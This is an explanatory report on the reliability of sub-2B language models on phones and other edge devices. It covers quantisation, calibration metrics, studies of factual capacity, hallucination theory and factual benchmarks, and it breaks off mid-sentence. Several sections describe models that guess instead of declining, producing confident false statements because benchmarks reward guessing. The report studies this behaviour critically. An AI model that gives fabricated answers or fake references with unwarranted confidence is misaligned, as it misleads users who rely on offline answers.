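# Reliability of language models under two billion parameters on edge devices

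## What models under two billion parameters are and how reliability is measured

A language model is a program that continues text. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next piece; software picks one piece, appends it and runs the computation again. The model's parameters are the learned numbers that determine these probabilities. The largest models have so many parameters that they need a data centre. Models with fewer than about two billion, or sub-2B models, fit on an edge device, which is hardware at the place of use, such as a phone or a single-board computer. Similar small models already ship in quantity. *Demystifying Small Language Models for Edge Deployment* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey from the computational linguistics conference ACL, lists Chrome, Edge and Opera among the browsers with access to a local model, and recent Google and Samsung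 phones among the devices.

Often the phone has no connection, or the developer chose not to use one, and neither a larger model nor a person checks the small model's answer before someone relies on it. Reliability then depends on how often the model is wrong and on whether its output contains any sign that an answer is wrong.

### From parameters to an answer

A model reads and writes text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A token is often a short word or part of a longer one. The vocabulary of Qwen3.5-2B, a model from Alibaba's Qwen team, has 248,320 entries. During most of training, the model assigns probabilities to the next token of a real passage, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually follows slightly more probable. Liquid AI trained its 1.2-billion-parameter family on 28 trillion tokens this way, according to *Introducing LFM2.5*. This kind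 of training produces a base model, which further training on instructions and conversations turns into a chat or "instruct" model.

Language models are trained to predict likely continuations of a text, whether or not those continuations are true. A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or that the source given to the model does not support. Google DeepMind warns in its Gemma 4 documentation that the models "are not knowledge bases" and may produce incorrect or outdated statements.

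A model's answer can depend on how the software picks each token. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after "The capital of Australia is" a model assigns 55% to Canberra, 40% to Sydney and 5% to a third token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the answer is Canberra every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same model answers Sydney 40% of the time. A setting called temperature, T, adjusts the probabilities before sampling. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 100%. At T = 1 nothing changes, while at T = 0.5 Canberra's share grows to about 65%.

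Developers tend to recommend sampling. Google DeepMind advises a temperature of 1.0 and limits sampling to the 64 most probable tokens, then to the most likely of those that together hold 95% of the probability. OpenBMB, a Chinese lab that specialises in small models, recommends the same temperature and 95% cutoff for MiniCPM5-2B. With these settings, a system's answers can change from run to run by design, so a benchmark run with greedy decoding measures a different system.

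### The memory arithmetic

The weights of a model (its parameters as stored in memory) take up

bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

The parameters of a 1.54-billion-parameter model, the size of Alibaba's older Qwen2.5-1.5B, take up about 6.2 GB at 32 bits each, 3.1 GB at 16 bits, 1.5 GB at 8 bits and 0.77 GB at 4 bits. The phones that Lu and colleagues tested had 8 or 12 GB of memory, shared between the operating system and all apps. On the 8 GB phones, the model would leave little memory for anything else at 32 bits but would fit easily at 4 bits.

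Quantisation means storing parameters with fewer bits. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so the software typically splits the parameters into small blocks, stores a scale for each block, and rounds every parameter to the nearest of 16 steps on that scale. The scales also take space, and real files are somewhat larger than the formula predicts. Alibaba's MNN-Pocket-0.3B, with about 300 million parameters, should need 150 MB at 4 bits, but kv.by's *Alibaba представила компактную ИИ-модель MNN-Pocket-0.3B* gives 173 MB. Some developers use fewer than 4 bits. The company PrismML restricts each parameter to −1, 0 or +1, and by its own account stores a Qwen3.5-based 2B model in about 0.43 GB, as IT之家's *Ternary Bonsai 2 系列 AI 模型登场* reported in October 2026.

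Quantisation also saves time, because the processor has to fetch the weights from memory again for every token it generates, and this fetching is the bottleneck. Lu and colleagues found that the best 4-bit format halved the time per generated token on average for Phi-1.5, a 1.3-billion-parameter model. It helped much less with reading the prompt (13% at a length of 50 tokens), because one pass over the weights serves many prompt tokens at once. Rounding the weights also changes the computation and sometimes the answer, so a test of the 16-bit release is only indirect evidence about the 4-bit copy on a phone.

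Besides its weights, a model needs memory for the KV cache. This cache stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for every token in the conversation so far, so that the software doesn't have to recompute them at each step. Its size is 2 × layers × heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens, counting only the layers and heads that keep such a cache. Qwen3.5-2B has 24 layers, but only 6 of them use attention that needs a growing cache, each with 2 key-value heads of 256 numbers. At 16 bits, the cache takes 12,288 bytes per token, which is about 0.1 GB for a context of 8,192 tokens. At the model's full context of 262,144 tokens, it takes 3.2 GB, more than three times the size of the weights at 4 bits. If all 24 layers kept a cache, it would be four times as large. IBM took a similar approach with its Granite 4.0 Nano models. Gabe Goodhart, an architect at the company, told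 IBM Think that of perhaps 40 layers "only four or five use full attention".

Lu and colleagues measured total memory use on a Jetson board, a small computer for robots, running models with 0.1 to 3 billion parameters at 4 bits and a context of 2,048 tokens. The models used between 275 and 2,456 MB. Memory use grew roughly in line with parameter count. Most exceptions were due to vocabulary size, because the software reserves working memory for a score for every token in the vocabulary. Bloom-560M, which has a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens, needed 492 MB of working memory, 3.5 times as much as OpenELM-1.1B, which has twice as many parameters but a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

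### Current families, and what the names count

In late 2026, six model families account for much of what developers and researchers run at this scale. The sizes below come from the models' names, with the total number of parameters in brackets where it differs.

| Family | Developer | Under two billion | Close relatives above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Alibaba | 0.8B, 2B (1.88 billion) | 4B |
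| MiniCPM5 | OpenBMB | 1B | 2B (2.52 billion) |
| Gemma | Google | Gemma 3, from 0.27B | Gemma 4 E2B (5.1 billion) |
| LFM2.5 | Liquid AI | 1.2B | 2.6B, 8B-A1B |
| Granite | IBM | 4.0 Nano | 4.2 3B |
| Llama 3.2 | Meta | 1B | 3B |

Models under two billion parameters vary in age. Llama 3.2 dates from September 2024 and still appears in new work such as *Small Language Models for Smart Data Model Classification at the Edge* (2026), alongside Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5. Google's newer Gemma 4 has no version under two billion parameters. Liquid AI's newest text model, which the company presented in *Deploy local agents everywhere with LFM2.5-2.6B* (2026), is also larger than that.

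OpenBMB puts MiniCPM5-2B, Qwen3.5-2B and Gemma 4 E2B in a "2B class", but "2B" means at least three different things. MiniCPM5-2B has 2,516,756,480 parameters, or 1.98 billion without its embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back. Qwen3.5-2B has fewer than two billion even with its embeddings, which account for about half a billion by its published dimensions (248,320 tokens times 2,048 numbers). The "E" in Gemma 4 E2B stands for "effective", and Google DeepMind counts 2.3 billion effective parameters and 5.1 billion in all. The difference is large per-layer tables that the model only looks values up in and does not compute with, but that still have to be stored. Google's *Gemma 4* page for developers lists the E2B file at 2.58 GB, about what 5.1 billion parameters take at 4 bits and more than double the 1.15 GB that 2.3 billion would need.

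Some models are also described by their "active" parameters, the ones used to process a given token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Gemma 4 26B A4B has 25.2 billion parameters but uses 3.8 billion for any one token, through 8 of its 128 experts plus one that is always on. It runs nearly as fast as a 4B model but needs as much memory as a 25B one. LFM2.5-8B-A1B, with about one billion active parameters, is the most likely to mislead someone looking for a one-billion-parameter model. The total is the safer guide to reliability, because what a model has learned can be stored in any of its parameters, including those a given token doesn't use.

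Even an accurate parameter count only partly predicts how well a model performs. Lu and colleagues reviewed 68 models of 100 million to 5 billion parameters from 24 organisations, released between May 2022 and September 2024, and scored them on ten datasets of common-sense and exam-style questions. Among models of 1 to 1.4 billion parameters with public training data, average accuracy ranged from 38% to 58%. The best of them, DCLM-1B, beat Pythia-2.8B (45%), a model more than twice its size and a year and a half older. Lu and colleagues credit the quality of the training data more than its quantity. Among newer models, too, a larger model doesn't always score higher. In May 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave MiniCPM5-1B 17.9 points on its index of general ability, against 16.3 for Qwen3.5-2B and 10.5 for Qwen3.5-0.8B (*OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the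 leading 1B open-weights model*, 2026).

The survey's claim that small models now outperform those with 7 billion parameters should be treated with caution because it relies on Microsoft's Phi family. That family's leading model, Phi-3.5-mini, has well over two billion parameters, and Lu and colleagues mention that its training may have fitted the test datasets too closely. *Beyond Fluent Generation* (2026), a study of tool use by sub-2B models, gives a widely applicable warning that when a comparison mixes base and chat models, its results describe those particular releases and do not isolate the effect of size.

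### Reasons to run a model locally

*Edge-first language model inference* (Jang and Morabito, 2025) gives the four usual reasons for running models on edge devices: lower cost, lower latency (the wait for an answer), better reliability and better privacy. "Reliability" here means that the service keeps working, not that its answers are right. IBM's examples of local use are a passenger drafting email on a plane without wifi and a hospital analysing patient records behind its firewall.

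Running a model on the device keeps data private and removes the need for a network, but it doesn't necessarily lower latency. *Small Models, Big Tasks* (2025) timed DeepSeek-Coder, a model of about 1.3 billion parameters, at 5.6 seconds per request on a server and over 60 seconds on an edge device. Compression had cut the model's memory use from 5,386 to 1,678 MB, but the edge hardware was too slow for this to make up the difference. Islam, Deng and colleagues (2025) note in *Characterizing and Understanding Energy Footprint and Efficiency of Small Language Model* that energy is also limited. These limits matter for reliability because most ways of catching an error, such as asking again, reasoning at greater length, or running a second model as a checker, require extra computation.

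### What an error leads to

In factual use, a wrong answer leaves someone with a false belief, but a person can still catch the error before it causes harm. For example, a phone might tell a traveller the wrong century for a cathedral's completion, and the traveller can look it up later. In decision-critical use, the output determines an action or a choice that is hard to undo, as when a medic out of radio contact asks a handheld device for a drug dose by body weight and gives the injection. The two questions may be equally easy for the model, but a wrong dose can do more harm than a wrong date, so a warning with the answer would be worth more to the medic.

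People cite the second kind of use as one reason to run models locally. *Tiny Models, Tough Limits* (Pissinou Makki, Lago Enamorado and colleagues, 2026) names disaster-response drones, in-vehicle assistants and field medical devices as settings where the cloud link is unreliable and the answer has to arrive in under a second. These settings also offer the least chance to check the answer with another source.

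Developers are cautious about these models in their own documentation. Qwen limits the intended use of Qwen3.5-2B to prototyping, fine-tuning for specific tasks, and research. OpenBMB says that no expert has reviewed its model's responses on health, finance, or law. According to *Faster Reasoning at the Edge*, Liquid AI recommends its 1.2B reasoning model for extracting data and running tools but advises against using it for knowledge-intensive tasks.

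*Flock.io Launches AI Decision Model Built on Qwen for Edge Deployment* (2026), a press release, promotes a fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B for making decisions entirely offline in finance, healthcare and defence. It reports a success rate of 87.8% on 1,710 tasks, which means about 209 failures. Whether a failure rate of about 12% is tolerable depends on what the decisions are and on whether the failures came with low confidence, so that a system could have held them back. The success rate doesn't show how confident the model was when it failed.

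### Four properties that one score hides

Accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right. Calibration is how closely its confidence matches its accuracy. In a well-calibrated model, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. Stability means that the answer stays the same when only irrelevant details change, such as the wording, the formatting or the random draw. Willingness to abstain is how readily a model declines to answer or says it doesn't know. A model can easily have one of these properties without the others. If it ranks Sydney above Canberra when asked for Australia's capital, then under greedy decoding it will be perfectly stable and wrong every time. A model that declines every question never states a falsehood, but it also gives no correct answers.

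Accuracy scores depend on how the test is set up. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, Qwen reports 55.3% for Qwen3.5-2B when it answers directly and 66.5% when it first writes out its reasoning. OpenBMB repeated the test and got 64.3%. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, Qwen3.5-0.8B scores 11.9% with reasoning switched on. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so lack of knowledge alone can't explain the result, and many responses probably contained no usable answer. Lu and colleagues' survey avoids that problem by checking which of the given continuations the model assigns the highest probability. This method produces an answer to every question, so the score can't show when a model would have declined to answer.

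The simplest measure of stability is prompt spread, the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy when the same questions are asked in different wordings or formats. Running a single prompt repeatedly also measures the variation that comes from sampling.

Measuring abstention requires separating wrong answers from declined ones. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. If a model gets 20 questions of 100 right, gets 56 wrong and declines 24, its hallucination rate is 56/80, or 70%. Other studies divide by all questions, which would give 56%, or by attempted ones, which would give 74%. Artificial Analysis' *Mobile Device Benchmark Set Methodology* uses the first definition for a test of 6,000 factual questions, because a small model isn't expected to know obscure facts, but a trustworthy one should decline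 when it doesn't know. The benchmark admits models that take up less than 8 GB after quantisation, including the cache, so at 4 bits it allows models several times larger than two billion parameters.

The hallucination rate measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of declining when it lacks the correct answer, so it makes sense only alongside accuracy. Suppose a better-informed model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and 48 wrongly, and declines the other 12. It gives fewer false answers, but its hallucination rate is 48/60, or 80%.

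Including latency and memory in the score makes reliability even harder to judge. *How Small Can 6G Reason?* (2026) ranks models by accuracy divided by the product of latency and memory. The 350-million-parameter LFM2-350M scores highest, at 191.7 (in units of ten thousand), followed by Qwen2.5-1.5B at 56.4 and Qwen2.5-7B at 20.3, although the order by accuracy is the reverse, with the 7B model first. The score is a reasonable measure of efficiency, at least for the data-centre processors used in the study. It would be a poor guide for the medic's device, because a small, fast model can score well even if many of its answers are wrong.

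### Measuring whether confidence means anything

A model's confidence can be measured in two ways. Stated confidence is the level of confidence the model gives, in words or numbers, when asked. Token probability is the probability the model assigned to the text it produced, and reading it requires access to the model's internal output. A confident error is a wrong answer with high confidence on either measure, though the threshold for high confidence varies between studies.

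Expected calibration error (ECE) is the weighted average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Answers are sorted into groups of similar confidence, and the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group is weighted by the group's share of the answers. If a model states 95% confidence in each of ten answers and three are correct, all ten fall into one group with 30% accuracy, and the ECE is 65 percentage points, or 0.65.

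AUROC measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The three correct and seven wrong answers make 21 pairs. Because the confidence never varies, every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5.

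A device can answer only when the model's confidence reaches a threshold and decline otherwise. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective accuracy is its accuracy on those questions. In the table, the ten answers stay the same, with three correct, and only their confidence changes.

| Confidence on the ten answers | ECE | AUROC | Threshold | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
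| 95% on all | 0.65 | 0.5 | 90% | 100% | 30% |
| 30% on all | 0 | 0.5 | 90% | 0% | undefined |
| 60% on four wrong answers, 95% on the rest | 0.51 | 0.79 | 90% | 60% | 50% |
| 99% on the correct answers, 95% on the wrong ones | 0.67 | 1 | 97% | 30% | 100% |

The second row is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a user choose which answers to trust. The last row has the worst calibration of the four, and a user who took its 95% literally would be badly misled, yet a threshold of 97% separates every right answer from every wrong one. Someone must first find that threshold using questions with known answers, and it must also hold for the questions people ask later. If the device has a connection, it can pass questions that fall below the threshold to a larger model or a person instead of declining to answer. This is called a handoff, and the threshold determines how often it happens.

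## Theory and scaling studies: how many facts a small model can hold

A model working offline can reliably answer a factual question only if its weights store the answer from training. It is hard to measure how much the weights hold when a model has learned from ordinary text, because nobody knows exactly which facts the text contained or how often each one appeared. Researchers therefore train models on invented facts instead.

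### Two bits per parameter

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) uses a program that generates fictional people. It gives each person a random name, birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, then writes these up in a few English sentences. Because every value is drawn at random, the information in it is easy to count. A birth date is one of 67,200 possibilities (200 years of 12 months with 28 days each), so specifying one takes log₂ 67,200, or about 16 bits. Specifying one of 300 universities takes about 8 bits. Each person's attributes total 47.6 bits, not counting the name.

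Allen-Zhu and Li then trained models from scratch on nothing but these biographies. For each attribute,

bits learned = log₂(number of possible values) − remaining uncertainty in bits.

The remaining uncertainty is the average −log₂ of the probability that the model gives to the right value. A model that gives the right birth date a probability of 1 has learned all 16 bits. One that splits its probability evenly among four dates, including the right one, has learned 14 bits, and one that spreads it evenly over all 67,200 has learned none. The capacity per parameter is the total number of bits learned about all people, including a similar count for the names, divided by the number of parameters.

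The models followed the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with 1 million to 500 million parameters and 16-bit arithmetic. After training on each fact 1,000 times in varied wording, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Depth and width made little difference. To check that the models could use the stored facts, Allen-Zhu and Li trained them to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. The models could retrieve most of the knowledge. When each person had only one biography in one fixed wording, the models could recite it but answered almost no questions about it correctly.

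At 2 bits per parameter, a 1.5-billion-parameter model holds about 3 billion bits (375 MB), enough to store the attributes of 63 million invented people. This figure is extrapolated, though not far, from an experiment whose largest model was a third that size. For comparison, Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge.

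A real model will hold fewer facts than this, because the training conditions were ideal. When each fact appeared only 100 times, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. In another experiment, seven eighths of the training text was junk, describing other people who each appeared too rarely for the model to learn anything about them. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the junk cut the capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20. Adding a special token to the start of the useful text, much as a web address marks a Wikipedia page, reduced the loss to a factor of 2. Training on web text is probably more like the experiment with junk than the one without it.

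Allen-Zhu and Li also rounded the trained models to lower precision. At 8 bits per parameter, the models lost almost no capacity. At 4 bits, the precision common on phones, capacity dropped to 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter, so a 1.5-billion-parameter model would hold about 1 billion bits. On these numbers, 4-bit storage is less efficient for factual knowledge, because a model with half as many parameters at 8 bits would take up the same 0.75 GB and hold about 1.5 billion bits. But the 4-bit result comes from one rounding method, GPTQ, applied after training. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that good 4-bit models may need to take the rounding into account during training.

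### Why another study found 3.6

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, or 5.4 billion bits for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The estimate comes from training models on uniformly random data rather than facts. This data has no patterns to learn, so a model could predict it better than chance only by storing it. As the dataset grew, the amount stored levelled off at a limit that depended on the model's size.

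The two studies counted different things, so the higher figure doesn't mean that a model can hold nearly twice as many facts. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the information that identifies an attribute or a name, though their models also had to spend some capacity on the sentences around it, whereas every stored bit of the random data counted. The number of bits per parameter also depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied a method modelled on that of Morris and colleagues to its own family of small models, with random labels, and found 0.78 bits per parameter. For a question about birthdays or capitals, 2 bits is the most relevant of the three figures, because it alone measures facts a user could ask for.

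Morris and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary text memorise until their capacity is full, then memorise individual examples less as they begin to generalise. Current small models have been trained on far more text than they could store. Liquid AI's 1.2-billion-parameter models, for example, were trained on 28 trillion tokens. At 2 bits per parameter, that is more than 11,000 tokens for every bit of capacity.

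### What it would take to memorise Wikidata

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, used real facts, mainly from a commercial table of 10 million companies with 22 fields, such as founding date and registered capital. (A different group wrote the survey of edge models.) They trained models of 20 million to 500 million parameters to complete a prompt that named a company and a field, and defined a model's capacity as the largest number of facts it could reproduce exactly at least 95% of the time. Capacity grew in proportion to model size. A line fitted to the results for models with up to 38 million parameters, not counting embeddings, predicted the capacity of a model eight times larger.

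The same approach led to their best-known estimate, that a model would need 1,000 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, to memorise Wikidata, a public database with about 15 billion entries of this kind. The estimate assumes that the model is trained on every entry 100 times, learns nothing else, and has to meet the 95% standard. It also extends a line fitted to models of at most half a billion parameters by a factor of more than a thousand.

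Using the same line for a sub-2B model is much safer, because the model is only a few times larger than the models tested. By this estimate, a model with 1.5 billion parameters outside its embeddings would hold about 22 million entries, or 0.15% of Wikidata. The biographies suggest a much higher number, since Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 1 bit per parameter at 100 exposures corresponds to about 160 million separate attributes. The two kinds of fact differ in length, difficulty and the standard for having learned one, so neither number should be read as a forecast of how many facts a real product would hold.

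Lu and colleagues also found that the models stored facts inefficiently. Learning who runs a company barely helped a model learn which company that person runs, and it had to store the two directions as if they were unrelated facts. The models memorised almost nothing to the required standard with fewer than about 35 passes over the data, and facts learned later overwrote earlier ones. A fact that appears only a few times in a large training set is therefore unlikely to be retained, which is why Lu and colleagues recommend supplying such facts through retrieval.

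Even so, the models did better than chance on some facts that were not in their training data. They did best on the types of fact that were also easiest to memorise, where the value correlates with the name. Correct guesses based on this correlation count as knowledge in a benchmark, but the same guessing also produces plausible answers about companies the model was never trained on.

### Recall as a function of size and topic

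In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) measured how model size and topic frequency combine in released models. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from "energy", which has 8.6 million publications in the OpenAlex database, to "school dropout prevention in rural areas", which has 32. Because the training data is not public, they used the publication count as a proxy for how often a topic came up in training. Models without a separate reasoning mode ran at temperature 0.

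An automated service called SourceVerify then looked up all 8,913 references and gave each an authenticity score based on its title, identifier, authors, year and venue. Matching fields raise the score, contradicted fields lower it, and fields missing from the reference don't count. For example, a reference with the right title, authors and venue but the wrong year and no identifier scores 0.6. Smith and colleagues multiplied this score by one for relevance to the topic to get a quality score between 0 and 1. One of them co-founded SourceVerify, so the other four checked the service against human reviewers. It agreed with them on 94.4% of ratings. All its errors were real papers it failed to confirm, so it passed no invented references as real.

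For the main analysis, they fitted a curve to 16 dense models (models that use all their parameters for every token) with 1 to 405 billion parameters:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19).

P is the number of parameters in billions, the unit that matches the study's scores, and S is the number of publications on the topic. σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The fit has an R² of 0.599, so size and topic frequency together explain about 60% of the variation across the 384 combinations of model and topic. Size alone explains 42%.

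Smith and colleagues motivate the curve with the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has independent directions to store them in. In this account, the concepts overlap, so recalling one brings up interference from the others, and the model recalls a fact when its signal is stronger than the interference. More parameters reduce the interference, and more mentions of the fact in training strengthen the signal. Their data fit this explanation but don't rule out others.

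They describe three regimes:

- **Floor.** The models fill in a template. Llama 3.2 1B, the only sub-2B model in the study, produced 215 references, of which SourceVerify could verify 22. Eight of its nine references on political science were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B, a much larger model, used "Smith" as a first author in all 24 topics.
- **Ramp.** Quality rises steadily with the logarithm of size and of topic frequency. Models often retrieve a real paper but get some of its details wrong. The share of fully verified references was 30% for Llama 3.1 8B and 72% for the 405B base model.
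- **Ceiling.** Further gains are small, because the models already know most of what there is to recall. The best model, DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1,600 billion parameters in total, had a quality of 0.847. Even so, it scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout.

Putting 1.5 billion parameters into the formula places a sub-2B model near the floor for every topic in the study.

| Topic | Publications | Quality at 1.5 billion parameters | Parameters needed for a quality of 0.5 |
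|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 8.6 million | 0.15 | 22 billion |
| Climate change | 1.2 million | 0.11 | 41 billion |
| Voter turnout | 10,283 | 0.04 | 180 billion |
| School dropout prevention in rural areas | 32 | 0.01 | 1,100 billion |

Scores on the common topics are about ten times higher than on the rarest one, but a user could not rely on a model of this size for references on either. References are demanding because several details have to be right at once.

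These values are rough. The formula gives a 1-billion-parameter model an average of about 0.05 over the 24 topics, while Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.078. Training also matters a lot at the low end of the curve. Qwen3 8B, with its reasoning mode off, scored 0.054, lower than Llama 3.2 1B, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.322. The study tested only English references with a single prompt, so the curve may look different for everyday facts.

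### Easier questions at the smallest sizes

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) used 1,311 short questions with a wider range of difficulty, after removing ambiguous ones. Li defined seven tiers of questions by testing models of increasing size. The first tier contains questions that Qwen2.5 0.5B can answer ("What is the capital of Norway?"). The second contains questions that model fails but the 7B version answers ("Who composed the Enigma Variations?"), and the third contains those that require Qwen3 32B. Li ran the models through a commercial service and a local server, so their numerical precision may vary.

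Gemma 3 1B correctly answered 81% of the first tier, 48% of the second, 9% of the third and about 1% of each of the rest, for an average of 20.4%. It missed about a fifth of the questions that a model half its size had answered correctly. Small models therefore differ in which common facts they get right, and testing one release is a poor guide to whether another will get a particular fact right.

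Gemma 3 270M averaged 14.3%. It scored only 30% on the first tier, but 17% on the fifth and 12% on the seventh, where the larger Gemma scored 1%. It is unlikely to have stored more obscure facts than the larger model. Half of the questions in those two tiers ask for the research field of a little-known computer scientist. Naming the right field without supporting detail earns half a point, and wrong answers lose no points. Li acknowledges that lucky guesses account for some of the points on the seventh tier.

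Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the average score rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size (R² = 0.91). On the fitted line, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scores 27%. For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted the score better than active parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments and the reference study are consistent with these results.

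Li also tested whether newer models hold more facts at the same size. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, open models of a given size gained about 2 points a month. On the factual questions they gained 0.13 points a month, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Li concludes that better training compresses skills such as reasoning but not facts. That is a little too strong, because the confidence interval extends to 0.33 points a month. This would be 4 points a year, about the same gain as making a model 80% larger. Still, a sub-2B model released in 2026 that does far better on a reasoning benchmark than its 2024 predecessor may know hardly any more facts.

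### From missing facts to false statements

Limited capacity explains why a small model often lacks the answer, but not why it gives a false one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a system that combines a short list of questions and answers with a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would know very little but never hallucinate. The paper attributes hallucination to the statistics of training and to the way developers grade models.

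Their argument about training rests on the idea that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Any model can serve as a judge of truth: call a statement true if the model assigns it a probability above some threshold, and false otherwise. Suppose such a judge faces a test made up half of true statements and half of plausible false ones. Apart from correction terms, which are small if the base model is well calibrated and there are many more ways to be wrong than right,

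share of false statements the model generates ≥ 2 × share of statements the judge gets wrong.

If the model's probabilities misclassify 10% of the test statements, at least about 20% of what it generates will be false. Facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, are especially hard to judge. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

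The result for birthdays doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so it applies to large models too. Size matters for another source of error the paper discusses, in which a model is too limited to represent the distinction between true and false. Together with the capacity results, this suggests that the set of facts a model can't judge is much larger for a sub-2B model. That set includes facts that appeared once in the training data and many that appeared dozens of times but that the model lacked the capacity to store.

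Further training could teach the model to decline such questions. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't because most popular benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never scores lower than declining. Take a small model that knows the answers to 20 of 100 questions and would guess 5% of the rest correctly. It scores 24 points and makes 76 false statements if it guesses, compared with 20 points and no false statements if it declines. A developer who picks the version with the higher score will pick the one that guesses.

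They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. An answer with probability p of being right scores p − 3(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if p is above 75%. The guessing model in the example would score 24 − 228 = −204, while the one that declines would still score 20.

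Penalizing wrong answers can reverse a comparison between models, as it does in Li's study of commercial models far larger than two billion parameters. Li uses factual scores to estimate the models' undisclosed sizes. With no penalty, the estimate is 2.2 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 0.54 trillion for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which declines to answer more often. When a wrong answer loses 2 points, the estimates become 1.3 trillion for GPT-4.1 and 1.5 trillion for Claude Opus 4.7.

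How much a model knows and how often it declines to answer can therefore vary independently. The reference study can't show whether small models would have declined, because its prompt asked for ten references and forbade commentary.

### When capacity alone would cause confident errors

If a model gives wrong answers only because it lacks space to store the facts, those answers should have low confidence. When a model has learned the format of the invented biographies but had no room for a particular person's birth date, the training objective favors spreading probability evenly over all 67,200 possible dates, at about 0.0015% each. Greedy decoding will still output one of them, and it will look to the user like any other answer. But software that reads the token probabilities could detect the low confidence and withhold the answer.

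Limited capacity alone would cause confident errors only if a full model concentrated its probability on a wrong answer instead of spreading it out. The interference that Smith and colleagues describe could have this effect if the model produces a well-known fact in place of a rarer one stored in an overlapping direction. Llama's repeated references to *Polyarchy* look like an example. But the study scored the finished references and did not measure the probability the model assigned to them, so it doesn't show whether these were confident errors or low-confidence guesses that happened to favour a famous book.

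Kalai and colleagues think that a small model may find it easier than a larger one to detect gaps in its knowledge. In the example from OpenAI's summary of their paper, a small model that knows no Māori can simply say so when asked a question in Māori, while a model that knows some has to work out how confident it should be. They add that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate.

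The example is convincing for subjects a model knows nothing about, but people will more often ask a phone about things the model half knows, where the gap is harder to notice. Li compared how well models knew the names of places and institutions with how well they knew their founding years. Models knew 30% of the names and 26% of the years for obscure ones, but 73% of the names and only 47% of the years for prominent ones. Recognising a famous bridge is therefore weak evidence of knowing when it opened, and a model that relied on familiarity to decide whether to answer would often be wrong. Wrong answers were also far more common for years (37–47%) than for capitals (under 1%), which Li explains by noting that any plausible four-digit number will pass for an answer. These figures average over many models, most of them much larger than two billion parameters.

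Finally, training a model to decline to answer would have to make little difference to its hallucination rate at a fixed size. Li's data suggest that it makes a large difference, at least in bigger models. On the three hardest tiers, GPT-4.1 and its mini version had hallucination rates of 98–99%, while the mini and nano versions of the later GPT-5 had rates of 3–4%. OpenAI doesn't publish their sizes, but by Li's curve GPT-5 nano holds about as many facts as an open model with over 20 billion parameters, so it is a poor guide to whether the same training would work in a model with one billion. To separate the effects of size and training, someone would have to train models of several sizes on the same text, reward them equally for declining, and see whether the smaller ones still gave more confident wrong answers.

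## Factual benchmarks: wrong answers and abstentions at different sizes

Comparing released models shows how often the models people install give a wrong answer when they could have declined, but it can't isolate the effect of size. AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, is useful for this comparison because it counts wrong answers and refusals separately and has results for a dozen sub-2B models.

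### How AA-Omniscience works

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. A program built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and revised or discarded ambiguous ones. The designers wanted questions that only an expert could answer. One asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place.

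The models answer without documents or tools. They are told to give only the answer and that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly. Gemini 2.5 Flash then assigns each response one of four grades. For the coke question, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If a model replies that it can't be certain without a reference table, the response counts as not attempted.

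For the hallucination rate, a partially correct answer is treated like a refusal: it is neither right nor wrong. The overall score, called the Omniscience Index, penalises wrong guesses:

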